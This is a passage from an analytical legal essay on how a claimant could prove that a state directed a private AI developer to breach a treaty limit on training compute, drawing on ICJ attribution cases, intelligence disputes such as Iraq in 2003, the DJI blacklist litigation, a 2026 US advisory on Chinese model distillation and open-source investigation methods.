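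The judges found no convincing evidence that Uganda controlled, or could control, how Bemba used its help. They did not have to decide how much control the law required, because Congo had not proved any instructions, direction or control.

Congo was more successful in proving that Uganda had occupied Ituri, a district in the north-east of the country. In June 1999 General James Kazini, who commanded the Ugandan forces in Congo, signed a letter appointing a governor for a new province there. Uganda said it had disowned the appointment and disciplined him. The Court held that his conduct was clear evidence of Ugandan authority in Ituri, whether or not he had disobeyed orders. Kazini was a Ugandan officer, so Congo did not have to attribute a private group's acts to Uganda. But the letter was also far better evidence than second-hand reports, because a known official had signed it.

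Uganda still broke the law by supporting the rebels, because international law forbids states from supporting armed rebellion in other countries. A grant to an AI company normally breaks no such rule. The claimant could win on evidence of support alone only if the treaty prohibited that support.

### Evidence of an order

Chen and colleagues give an example of a company under a state's effective control. The state secretly hires a software firm to hide malicious code in a widely used program, oversees the work and ensures that the program reaches its targets. The evidence of control therefore includes the state's oversight and its role in distribution, as well as the contract. To make a similar case about a training run, the claimant would need to show how officials were involved in the decision to exceed the limit.

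A written instruction is the best evidence if it clearly covers the decision to exceed the treaty's limit on computation. A letter asking for "the most capable model possible" may come from an official who assumed that the company would respect the treaty. The claimant could rule out this explanation with an annex or reply in which the state and the company agreed on an amount of computation above the limit. The claimant would also have to show that the letter was authentic and that the company received it before committing to the training run.

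An approval may show only that a regulator checked the company's application. This is less plausible if the ministry sent back a plan that complied with the treaty and asked for a larger training run, or if the company was not free to withdraw. In the case over the mining of Nicaragua's harbors, Reagan had approved a plan from an agency of his own government, so his approval was part of the decision to carry out the operation.

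Payments can also be incriminating if the developer could earn them only by breaking the limit. Suppose a contract pays $100 million when a model passes certain tests. The government could say it expected the company to pass them with better algorithms rather than more computation. Experts would then have to show that this was unrealistic when the parties signed the contract. If the contract instead paid the company to use an amount of computation above the limit, the government would find it much harder to explain.

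A ministry may place officials inside a project to inspect it, protect military secrets or learn from the engineers, so their presence alone would not show that they were in charge. Spending approvals, staff assignments and access rights would help show whether the officials could enlarge or stop the training run, and meeting records might show whether they did. If the company went ahead over an official's objections, that would be evidence of its independence.

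Internal messages may show how the company understood a vague request. But an engineer who writes that "the ministry wants us to go over the limit" may be repeating a rumour, or a manager may have invented the request to win the board's approval. The investigator would need to trace the claim to an official, for example through that official's messages or a record of the conversation. If a foreign intelligence service intercepted the messages, the claimant would also have to prove that they were genuine, perhaps without revealing how they were obtained.

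Insiders can describe conversations that nobody wrote down, but they may have a grudge or only be repeating what colleagues told them. In the Nicaraguan case, former contra leader Edgar Chamorro stated that the CIA had chosen or approved the leaders of the main contra group and had "ordered" or "instructed" the group to take various actions. The Court used parts of his account, but treated his statements about attacks by the CIA's own men as probably hearsay, because his group had taken no part in them. An insider's testimony is more convincing if the witness attended the decisive meeting, had nothing to gain by speaking and gave details that independent records confirm.

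A statement by a leader may help both sides. The American general Wesley Clark testified that he had asked Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, how he could have allowed Mladić to kill so many people at Srebrenica. According to Clark, Milošević replied, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me." Milošević denied saying it. If he did say it, the remark is evidence that he knew of the danger, but also that Mladić had acted against his wishes.

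Finally, several companies might do the same thing at the same time. If five developers in one country all began runs above the limit in the same week, the state might have instructed them to, but they might also have received the same new chips or been responding to a rival's model. To rule out the other explanations, the claimant could show that the companies had been following different plans, that the change was against their commercial interests, and that developers abroad with the same chips and rivals had not begun such runs.

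### Regulation and direction

General regulation sets conditions for an industry and leaves each company to decide what to do within them. China's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) are an example of broad policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued them with seven other government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. A policy for a whole sector may explain why a developer built a model for factories, but it is not an instruction to that developer to train one.

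In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration gave some companies much more specific instructions, telling Alibaba and others to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a chip with AI uses, and to cancel existing orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the chips. After receiving the order, they told their suppliers to stop all work related to the chip, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*.

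A common instruction is a better explanation for the companies' decisions in the same week than each company separately concluding that the chip was poor value. People familiar with the matter said there had been such an instruction. A tribunal would still have reason for caution, because the decision was not public and those people would not give their names. The reported scope of the directive also changed within hours. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) carries a correction because the Financial Times had removed the word "all" from its description of the chips. Copies of the directive, or cancellation notices that cited it, would be much stronger evidence.

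An American case from 2026 shows how a government's contact with a company can develop into an order. In April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that some government agencies wanted to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with advanced hacking abilities. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that both sides described the meeting in friendly terms. Nothing they disclosed amounted to an instruction.

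Later that month the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to an unnamed official cited in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Such opposition puts a company under pressure, but the company may still be free to proceed. An investigator would want to know whether officials had threatened consequences if Anthropic went ahead.

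On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) drew on the company's statement, and an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. The evidence for this order is far stronger than the evidence for the Chinese directive, because both the sender and the recipient acknowledged it.

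Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused both models for all users, although the directive covered only foreign nationals. The company did this to make sure it complied. If cutting off American customers had somehow broken a treaty, the two sides could have disputed whether the cutoff was a natural part of carrying out the order or the company's own choice.

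Both governments were regulating, but they were also telling particular companies to carry out particular acts. An instruction can be direction even if it is called "regulation". An official who requires a developer to finish a specified run has given an instruction, even if the requirement appears in a licence. The claimant has to compare what the government told the company to do with what the company did.

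### When the order was about something else

Suppose investigators obtained the full text of the Nvidia directive, and a company that received it later trained a model that exceeded a limit on AI training. The directive would prove that the regulator could send the company unpublished instructions, and the cancelled orders would show that the company obeyed at least one. But the directive would not prove that anyone had told the company to train the model, and an instruction to cancel chip orders does not obviously make a larger training run more likely. Similarly, the American letter concerned who could use two models that Anthropic had already trained, and it is not evidence that officials had asked the company to train them.

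The Court kept such questions separate in the earlier cases. The CIA's instructions to mine Nicaragua's ports did not make the contras' killings acts of the United States. Kazini's letter helped prove that Uganda had occupied Ituri, but Congo still lacked specific evidence of Ugandan authority in other areas.

An earlier order would be more useful as evidence if it belonged to the same project as the prohibited run. A ministry might have told the developer in January to reserve an entire data centre, and in February to postpone its commercial work. If the run began in March, the government would have to explain why it had wanted the computing power. It could reply that it had planned a run just below the limit and that the company had enlarged it without permission. The claimant would then need the original plan for the run and evidence of who changed it.

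## Using secret intelligence as proof

A foreign intelligence service may know what officials said to a developer even if no public record shows it. It may have recorded a telephone call (an intercept), recruited someone who attended a meeting (an agent) or copied a contract from a ministry's server. Any of these sources could supply direct evidence that the state ordered a training run, whereas loans and shareholdings are only circumstantial evidence.

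Intercepted calls, agents' reports and copied documents can all mislead. People speak loosely on the telephone, and a translator may choose the wrong word. An agent may invent stories to keep getting paid. A copied contract may be a forgery, or a draft that nobody signed. A tribunal would normally question the witness or examine the original, but the intelligence service often wants to prevent this. If it plays the recording, the official learns that someone was listening and changes telephones. If it describes a meeting of four people, the government may work out which of them was the agent. If it reveals nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the source is reliable or even exists.

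The International Court of Justice has no established way of hearing evidence that the other side may not see. Under its Statute, each party receives a copy of every document the other produces, and the accused state can attend hearings that are closed to the public. When the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case in January 1985, it said it would not present sensitive intelligence in public or before a court with two judges from countries in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance.

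Unlawful collection is less of an obstacle. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, but it still relied on what the minesweepers found.

### Ways of presenting intelligence

| Form | What the claimant reveals | What the accused state can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Its conclusion, and perhaps how confident its analysts are | Any names, dates and places in the summary |
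| Declassified extract | Part of a recording, photograph or document | The translation, the context and whether the item is genuine |
| Private briefing | More detail, but only to chosen governments or officials | Usually nothing, because it isn't present |
| Review by a neutral expert | The material itself, to the expert alone | The expert's methods and published findings |
| Corroboration from open sources | Public records or satellite images that support the claim | All of the public material, but not the secret source |

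The more specific a summary of secret intelligence is, the easier it is for the accused government to answer. Suppose the claimant says that a deputy minister told the developer's chief executive on 3 March to double the size of a training run. The government could show that the deputy minister was abroad that day. If the claimant says only that "senior officials were involved", the government can do little except issue a denial, which would sound the same whether it was true or false.

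An extract from the intelligence gives the accused state more to respond to, but the claimant chooses which part to release. A private briefing can persuade allies to support an accusation, but their support adds little as evidence because they are all relying on the same source.

A neutral expert can check whether a summary matches the material behind it. Some national courts use a similar arrangement. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. But special advocates generally cannot discuss that evidence with the person they represent, who may be the only one able to explain that a meeting was innocent. An expert reviewing a developer's case would have the same difficulty.

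Corroboration is most useful when it can replace the secret source. If an agent reports that a ministry rewrote the developer's plans, and a former employee later produces the rewritten plans, the claimant can rely on the plans without mentioning the agent.

### Iraq at the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers, showed satellite images and described what informants had reported. Iraq's ambassador denied the accusations and said nobody could establish whether the recordings were genuine.

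Other people could check some of what Powell had released. In his version of one conversation, an officer was ordered to "clean out" certain areas and make sure nothing was there, but the State Department's own translation recorded an order to inspect those areas. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council nine days later that the movement of munitions in one pair of satellite images could just as easily have been routine. Powell had also presented Iraq's aluminium tubes as probable parts for enriching uranium. In March the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, reported no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything other than rockets.

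Nobody on the Council could test the claim that Iraq had biological laboratories on lorries. It came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. German intelligence had not let the CIA question him. Powell mentioned other sources as corroboration, but American military intelligence had already labelled one of them a fabricator.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. The first claims to fail were those that inspectors could check against what they had seen. A government that accused a rival of ordering a prohibited training run would need to allow similar checks, because after 2003 many states would not accept its word.

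### How the atomic energy agency uses intelligence

The IAEA has no spies of its own, but member states give it intelligence. In 2005 the United States began sharing documents, said to come from an Iranian laptop, that described work on uranium, explosives and a missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries.

The countries that supplied this material did not let the agency give Iran copies of much of it. Iranian officials therefore had to answer accusations based on documents they had been shown only in part or not at all. They accepted that some details were accurate, but said the work had civilian or conventional military purposes.

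The agency spent years checking the documents against information from more than ten member states, its own inspections, open sources and interviews with people involved in a secret nuclear supply network. It looked for agreement on technical details, names and dates. In November 2011 it judged the information to be "overall, credible". Its final assessment, in December 2015, was that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, but had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

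Inspectors can also use intelligence to decide where to look. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken a nuclear archive from Tehran, and it later named a warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. People could accept the samples as evidence without trusting the Israeli government or its archive.

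The agency's other major case concerned a building at Dair Alzour in Syria, which Israel bombed in September 2007. The United States waited seven months before publishing its intelligence, including photographs apparently taken inside the building, and by then Syria had cleared the site. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles that did not match the material Syria had declared. Syria said the building was a military site unconnected with nuclear work and that the uranium came from Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely and asked to return, but Syria refused.

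In May 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that a destroyed building in Syria was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Because this wording leaves some doubt, the evidence might not have met the International Court of Justice's "fully conclusive" standard. The evidence was enough for the agency's governing board to find that Syria had broken its obligations.

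An AI inspectorate could use similar methods to confirm that a data centre existed and held enough chips for a prohibited run. Proving that a government directed a private developer would be harder. Nobody disputed that the Syrian government had built the site at Dair Alzour, and a minister's instruction to a company leaves no material that inspectors could sample.

### Whether accusers must publish evidence

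Governments often make accusations without going to a court or inspectorate, particularly over cyber operations. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia, Britain and the United States, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts by states "should be substantiated". The group also said that tracing an operation to a state's territory might not be enough to attribute it to that state. A second group repeated both points in 2021.

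The groups set out how states ought to behave, but several governments deny that the law requires them to publish their evidence. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state had no legal obligation to reveal its evidence before taking appropriate action. Britain's attorney general took the same position on public disclosure in 2018, as did Germany in 2021. Their main practical reason is that publishing evidence would show attackers how to avoid detection.

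Governments that have faced accusations, including China and Russia, put more weight on the experts' statement. They argue that an accuser could otherwise use a claim that nobody can check to damage a state's reputation or justify sanctions against it. The intelligence claims made before the 2003 Iraq war show that this danger is real. But the statement's word "substantiated" does not require an accuser to publish its evidence. The accuser could show it privately to the accused government or to a neutral expert.

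Even if states need not publish evidence, they take a legal risk by acting on bad evidence. Countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation, are lawful only against the state that committed the breach. And a state that sues will have to produce evidence anyway.

### The DJI case

The US Department of Defense first put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022. DJI is the world's largest drone maker, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026). DJI had to challenge reasons that the department had partly blacked out, whereas WuXi AppTec, in the case described earlier, could read the documents behind the accusation and find the mistakes in them.

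DJI sued in October 2024, and the department listed it again in January 2025. In a report dated 6 December 2024, the department gave two main grounds for listing DJI. It called DJI a state-owned entity because three state investors had supplied "an unknown amount of funds". It also called DJI a "military-civil fusion contributor", a category for companies linked to China's efforts to combine civilian and military technology.

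Both sides agreed that the second ground had two parts. DJI had to fit one of several descriptions in the law, such as knowingly receiving government assistance through military planning bodies, and it had to contribute to China's defence industry. The department had blacked out all of the section on DJI's contribution except the heading.

Judge Paul Friedman suggested at a hearing in July 2025 that he might need to see the classified reasoning (Foretek, 2025, *Judge May Review Classified DOD Evidence In DJI Drone Case*). But he ruled without it on 26 September and let DJI's listing stand (*SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

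He did reject much of the department's case. According to ChannelNews' *DJI Loses US Court Battle Over Pentagon Blacklist*, he found that Chinese ministries and the Communist Party did not directly control DJI, and that a past state shareholding did not amount to operational control. DJI (2025) emphasised these findings in its response, but the company lost because he accepted that it received government assistance and contributed to the defence industry.

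The evidence of assistance was public. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks that these centres receive. DJI said it had never received anything through the scheme. In the appeals court's ruling of 14 August 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Bradley Garcia found it reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving the benefits. That inference met the lenient American standard, but the International Court of Justice would probably want a record of a payment.

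The appeals court disagreed with Friedman about DJI's contribution to the defence industry. He had relied on arguments by the department's lawyers and on facts from other parts of its report. American courts may uphold an official decision of this kind only for the reasons the officials gave, and in this case all those reasons were redacted. Garcia pointed out that the redacted reasons might have been unrelated to the facts the lawyers cited.

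The appeals court declined to read the secret version itself and sent the case back. Friedman may now examine the classified record, which the law allows the department to show to a judge alone, and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access. The appeals court left DJI on the list and rejected the company's other three arguments, including that it should have received advance notice. Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026) reported that DJI still welcomed the decision as a chance to "set the record straight".

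Under the ruling, a judge cannot guess at secret reasons and then approve them. The ruling leaves open whether the secret evidence is sound and whether DJI has a right to see it. If only the judge reads the evidence, DJI may still be unable to correct a simple mistake like the one about WuXi's shares. A lawyer with access to the documents could look for such mistakes, but might not be free to ask DJI about their contents.

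### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

The accusation concerns distillation, training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) since at least late 2024. They had allegedly used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies said this broke the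 American companies' terms of use.

The agencies accused the companies of all this conduct. They said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Awareness amounts at most to toleration, which does not satisfy Article 8. So even if the whole accusation were true, it would not make the distillation an act of the Chinese state.

In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Stan (2026) called the details about each company unusually specific. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the US agencies listed the American models, the skills copied and the approximate dates, but did not reproduce the account records or messages behind these claims. They also gave no source where they said the government was likely aware. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complained that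 the agencies had provided no evidence.

The details at least give the companies something to disprove. For example, the agencies said that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or got the end of the period wrong. DeepSeek could fairly ask which, and a tribunal would want an answer before relying on the rest of the list.

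There is other evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that this evidence was strong. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) recounts a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one of them, a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to produce training material for smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The paper supports the claim that Alibaba used American models' answers, but it doesn't show that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts or worked on the scale the agencies described.

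OpenAI and Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the agencies took their information from OpenAI's and Anthropic's records, the advisory and the accusations should count as one source.

The public evidence about the Chinese government is more helpful to China. AsiaOne reports that the government documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July, so a claimant could prove without any secret source that Beijing has known about the accusation since then at the latest. The claimant would need different evidence to prove that Beijing knew in 2024, or that it gave an order at any time.

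### China's reply

China's foreign ministry responded the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry did not respond to the claims about individual companies.

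China's Ministry of Commerce went further in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. The spokesperson called distillation a normal method that American companies also used, including on Chinese models, and said that some American companies imposed unfair terms on their users. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese developers, but did not say whether the Chinese government had known what the six companies were doing.

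A tribunal should infer very little from that omission, because the American agencies had not said who in the government knew, or when.

Others soon described the accusation in stronger terms. CyberScoop reported that, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the scale of the campaigns showed distillation to be a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy". But in their passage about scale, the agencies had called distillation the core of "these companies' AI model development". Only CyberScoop's wording suggests a government plan.

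In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The two chairmen wrote in the foreword that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They cited support from state funds, state shareholders and subsidised computing power, which is evidence of influence rather than of orders. The committees also drew on the September advisory, so their report is not fully independent support for the advisory.

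The report has a classified annex, which might contain better evidence. A claimant who wanted to use it against China would have to get at least part of it declassified, or find a neutral expert whom both governments trusted to read it.

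## Using open sources as proof

Open sources are materials that any member of the public can see, buy or request, such as satellite images, company filings and social media posts. A claimant can show them to the judges without putting an intelligence agent at risk, and the accused government can check them for mistakes.

### The traces a developer leaves

| Public trace | What it could show about the breach | What it could show about the state's role |
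|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | The size of a data centre and when it was running | Little, unless the site is on a military base or other state land |
| Procurement notices | Which chips or computing services a public body bought | That a ministry was a customer, and perhaps what model it wanted |
| Company filings | Spending on chips and data centres | State shareholders, grants and contracts |
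| Job advertisements | Hiring for unusually large training runs | Posts that involve working with a ministry |
| Research papers | The size of a model and how much data it learned from | Co-authors from state institutes, and who paid |
| Patents | Methods for training on many chips at once | Joint ownership with a state body |
| Leaked files | Plans or logs of the run | Contracts, instructions and messages from officials |
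| Posts by staff or officials | Dates and details of the run | Accounts of meetings, boasts and complaints |

Most of these traces are better evidence of the breach than of the state's role. Thermal images, for example, can contradict an official account of what a site is doing. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at an xAI data centre were on. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, published aerial thermal images that showed 33 turbines giving off heat.

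Power use also allows a rough estimate of how much computation a site could have done. Suppose a data centre drew 100 megawatts for 90 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site could run about 71,000 chips. At an average of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. But the company might have used the chips to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model, and the heat would look much the same.

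A research paper can give a more direct figure. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company hiding a prohibited run would be unlikely to publish such numbers.

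Papers can also mislead investigators about the state's role. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper in which researchers linked to China's military described building a tool called ChatBIT on Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta said its terms prohibited military use. The paper was good evidence that the researchers had used Llama, but investigators could not infer from it that the Chinese government had directed Meta.

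Leaked files offer the best chance of finding an order. In February 2024 somebody posted internal files from i-Soon, a private Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub. The files included employees' chats and records of contracts with Chinese police and intelligence agencies. A year later American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon had broken into some computers at the agencies' request and into others on its own initiative, hoping to sell the agencies what it found.

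If the allegations are true, Article 8 could cover the break-ins the agencies requested. It would not cover the others just because an agency later bought the stolen data. An investigator with a developer's leaked messages would have to separate the projects officials ordered from those the company started in the hope of a sale.

### The Berkeley Protocol

Web pages change and disappear, so an investigator who finds a useful post must be able to prove later what it said. The main guide to doing this is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first released in 2020. It divides an investigation into six stages.

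Suppose an investigator is looking into a developer and finds a job advertisement for an engineer to "coordinate the ministry's large-model project".

1. **Online inquiry.** The investigator searches for relevant material and records the search terms, websites and dates. Another person can then check whether the search looked only for evidence against the government.
2. **Preliminary assessment.** Before saving the advertisement, the investigator considers whether it is relevant, whether it looks reliable and how soon it might disappear. Collecting it should not endanger anyone or break the law.
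3. **Collection.** The investigator saves the whole page, its web address, its underlying code and any attached files, and notes who captured them and when. Software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the saved file.
4. **Preservation.** The investigator stores the original securely, works only on copies and logs everyone who handles it.
5. **Verification.** The investigator examines the source, the file and the content. Did the company post the advertisement itself? Do the file's date and format fit? Does the ministry have such a project?
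6. **Investigative analysis.** The investigator compares the advertisement with other evidence, considers other explanations and looks for gaps, which may lead to another search.

A hash can prove that nobody has changed the file since the investigator saved it, but the saved page could still be a forgery. Even a genuine advertisement might refer to a lawful project, so the investigator would still need evidence that the ministry's project included the prohibited run.

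The Protocol was written mainly for human rights and criminal investigations, and the International Court of Justice is free to weigh evidence that does not follow it. But following it would help a claimant answer questions about where a file came from and who could have altered it.

### How the International Court of Justice treats such material

The Court has been cautious about using press reports as evidence for decades. In paragraph 62 of *Nicaragua v. United States*, the judges said that press reports and books could not prove a fact by themselves, even if they seemed objective, but could sometimes help to corroborate one. In paragraph 63, they warned that many reports may come from a single source, in which case the reports, "however numerous", have no more value as evidence than that source.

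The judges contrasted this with the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, where the press coverage was consistent about the main facts and Iran had not denied them. The seizure was also a public event that many reporters could observe. An instruction to an AI developer would probably be given in private, so ten newspapers might all report it on the word of the same unnamed official.

In paragraph 61 of *DRC v. Uganda*, the Court said it would be careful with material prepared specially for the case or coming from a single source. It preferred evidence from the time of the events, from people with direct knowledge of them, and gave particular attention to reliable statements against the interests of the speaker's own state. An engineer's message written during a training run would therefore usually be better evidence than a statement the same engineer signed for the claimant two years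 later. A minister's post admitting that officials had asked for a larger run could be better still, if the minister really wrote it.

Documents can also damage the side that produces them. In 1996 Qatar filed its written case against Bahrain over their maritime boundary and disputed territories, including the Hawar Islands. The following year Bahrain challenged the authenticity of 82 of Qatar's documents. Qatar's own experts disagreed about whether the documents were physically genuine, and in September 1998 Qatar announced that it would no longer rely on any of the 82.

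The Court recorded Qatar's decision to withdraw the documents but never ruled on whether they were forged. In 2001 it awarded the Hawar Islands to Bahrain, relying on a British decision from 1939. Yves Fortier, the judge Bahrain had appointed, thought the Court should have done more than note the withdrawal, because the documents had affected Qatar's whole case. A claimant against an AI developer's home government should have independent experts test any leaked order before filing it, because withdrawing the order later could make the judges doubt the rest of the evidence.

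In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the ICJ weighed several kinds of evidence separately, devoting 12 paragraphs to witnesses, 24 to the reports of outside fact-finders and seven (paragraphs 121 to 127) to "other evidence". But much of the publicly available online material and satellite imagery also reached the judges through UN investigators. According to KIC News (2026), the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar said that witness statements and satellite images it had supplied were cited as key evidence at the hearings. The Court's figure of about 392 damaged or destroyed villages matches the one the UN fact-finding mission published in 2018, based partly on satellite images.

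A claimant in an AI case would probably do better to give its images and posts to independent investigators than to present thousands of files itself. The investigators could explain how they chose and checked the material, and the accused state could challenge their methods.

### Myanmar's military and the Facebook pages

The Myanmar case also provides the closest precedent for using digital traces to prove hidden state control. In 2018 Facebook removed hundreds of pages and accounts it had linked to Myanmar's military. Some had looked like independent pages about entertainment, beauty or general information, and ordinary readers could not see who ran them.

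The IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) later analysed the content of this network's pages and the connections between them. It covered 43 pages between July and December 2017, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). That period included the military's main campaign against the Rohingya, which began in August.

The investigators found more than 10,000 posts containing hate speech, according to Rohingya Vision's *IIMM announces Myanmar military's spread of anti-Rohingya hate speech*. One post drew over 200 comments inciting violence, including calls to shoot or expel Rohingya. These findings established what was on the pages. To show who was behind them, the investigators used three kinds of connection, which Dawn described:

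- Several pages had the same creators, administrators or editors.
- People regularly posted to the pages from IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) that the military also used.
- Identical material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes.

Each connection could have an innocent explanation. One marketing company might manage pages for many unrelated customers. An IP address might serve a whole building, or an internet provider might assign it to another customer the next day. Unrelated pages might copy the same popular post. Coincidences are also common in a large collection of pages. Among 2,000 pages there are almost 2 million pairs, so if one unrelated pair in 10,000 happened to publish the same post within five minutes, investigators would find about 200 such pairs.

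These explanations become much less plausible when the same pages share administrators, connections and posts over several months. Shared administrators and identical posts could show that one group ran the pages, but the military's IP addresses were particularly important because they connected that group to the military. The IIMM concluded that the military had secretly created the network and used it in a "systematic and coordinated" way to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya.

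News coverage of this analysis illustrates the Court's warning in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The Jakarta Post and Dawn both carried a report by the AFP news agency on the IIMM's findings, so the two newspapers and the analysis count as one source on the military's role.

Anyone could have noticed the identical posts, but the administrators' details and the IP addresses, which were the decisive evidence, were available only from Facebook's non-public records. Facebook said in 2020 that it had given the IIMM data from pages and accounts it had removed. The Gambia went to an American court to get such data too. In September 2021 Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ordered Facebook to hand over material and criticised the company for deleting "content that fueled a genocide" but not sharing it (Taipei Times, 2021). That December, a more senior judge set aside part of the order because of an American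 law protecting the privacy of stored communications.

The network became an important part of The Gambia's case. On 13 January 2026 its lawyer Arsalan Suleman told the Court that hundreds of military operatives had used fake accounts to reach millions of people, according to Maryknoll Magazine's *International Court* (2026). Matthew Smith of the human rights group Fortify Rights told TRT World that The Gambia also had an affidavit from a senior executive at Meta, Facebook's parent company. A sworn statement from the company that held the records could help to authenticate them, though Smith was a member of The Gambia's delegation and not a neutral observer.

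UN News' *Myanmar’s Rohingya people called ‘Muslim dogs’ before attacks, ICJ hears* (2026) describes a video, posted on Facebook in August 2017, in which a soldier appeared to encourage violence against the Rohingya. This evidence involved no hidden network. Investigators have to establish who the soldier in such a video is and when it was filmed, whereas with an anonymous page they first have to find out who controls it.

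The ICJ examined the military's Facebook network in paragraphs 161 to 168 of its judgment, under the heading "Facebook military network", directly after examining hate speech by the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and by the army itself. The heading implies that the judges accepted the military's link to the pages, but not which evidence persuaded them. The IIMM had given its Facebook analysis to both sides, but its account of the judgment does not say clearly whether that analysis was one of the six reports to which the judges gave considerable weight.

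The Court later treated anti-Rohingya hate speech as one of the factors supporting an inference of genocidal intent, even though the separate claim of incitement failed. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the Court's finding that the state's actions had portrayed the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat".

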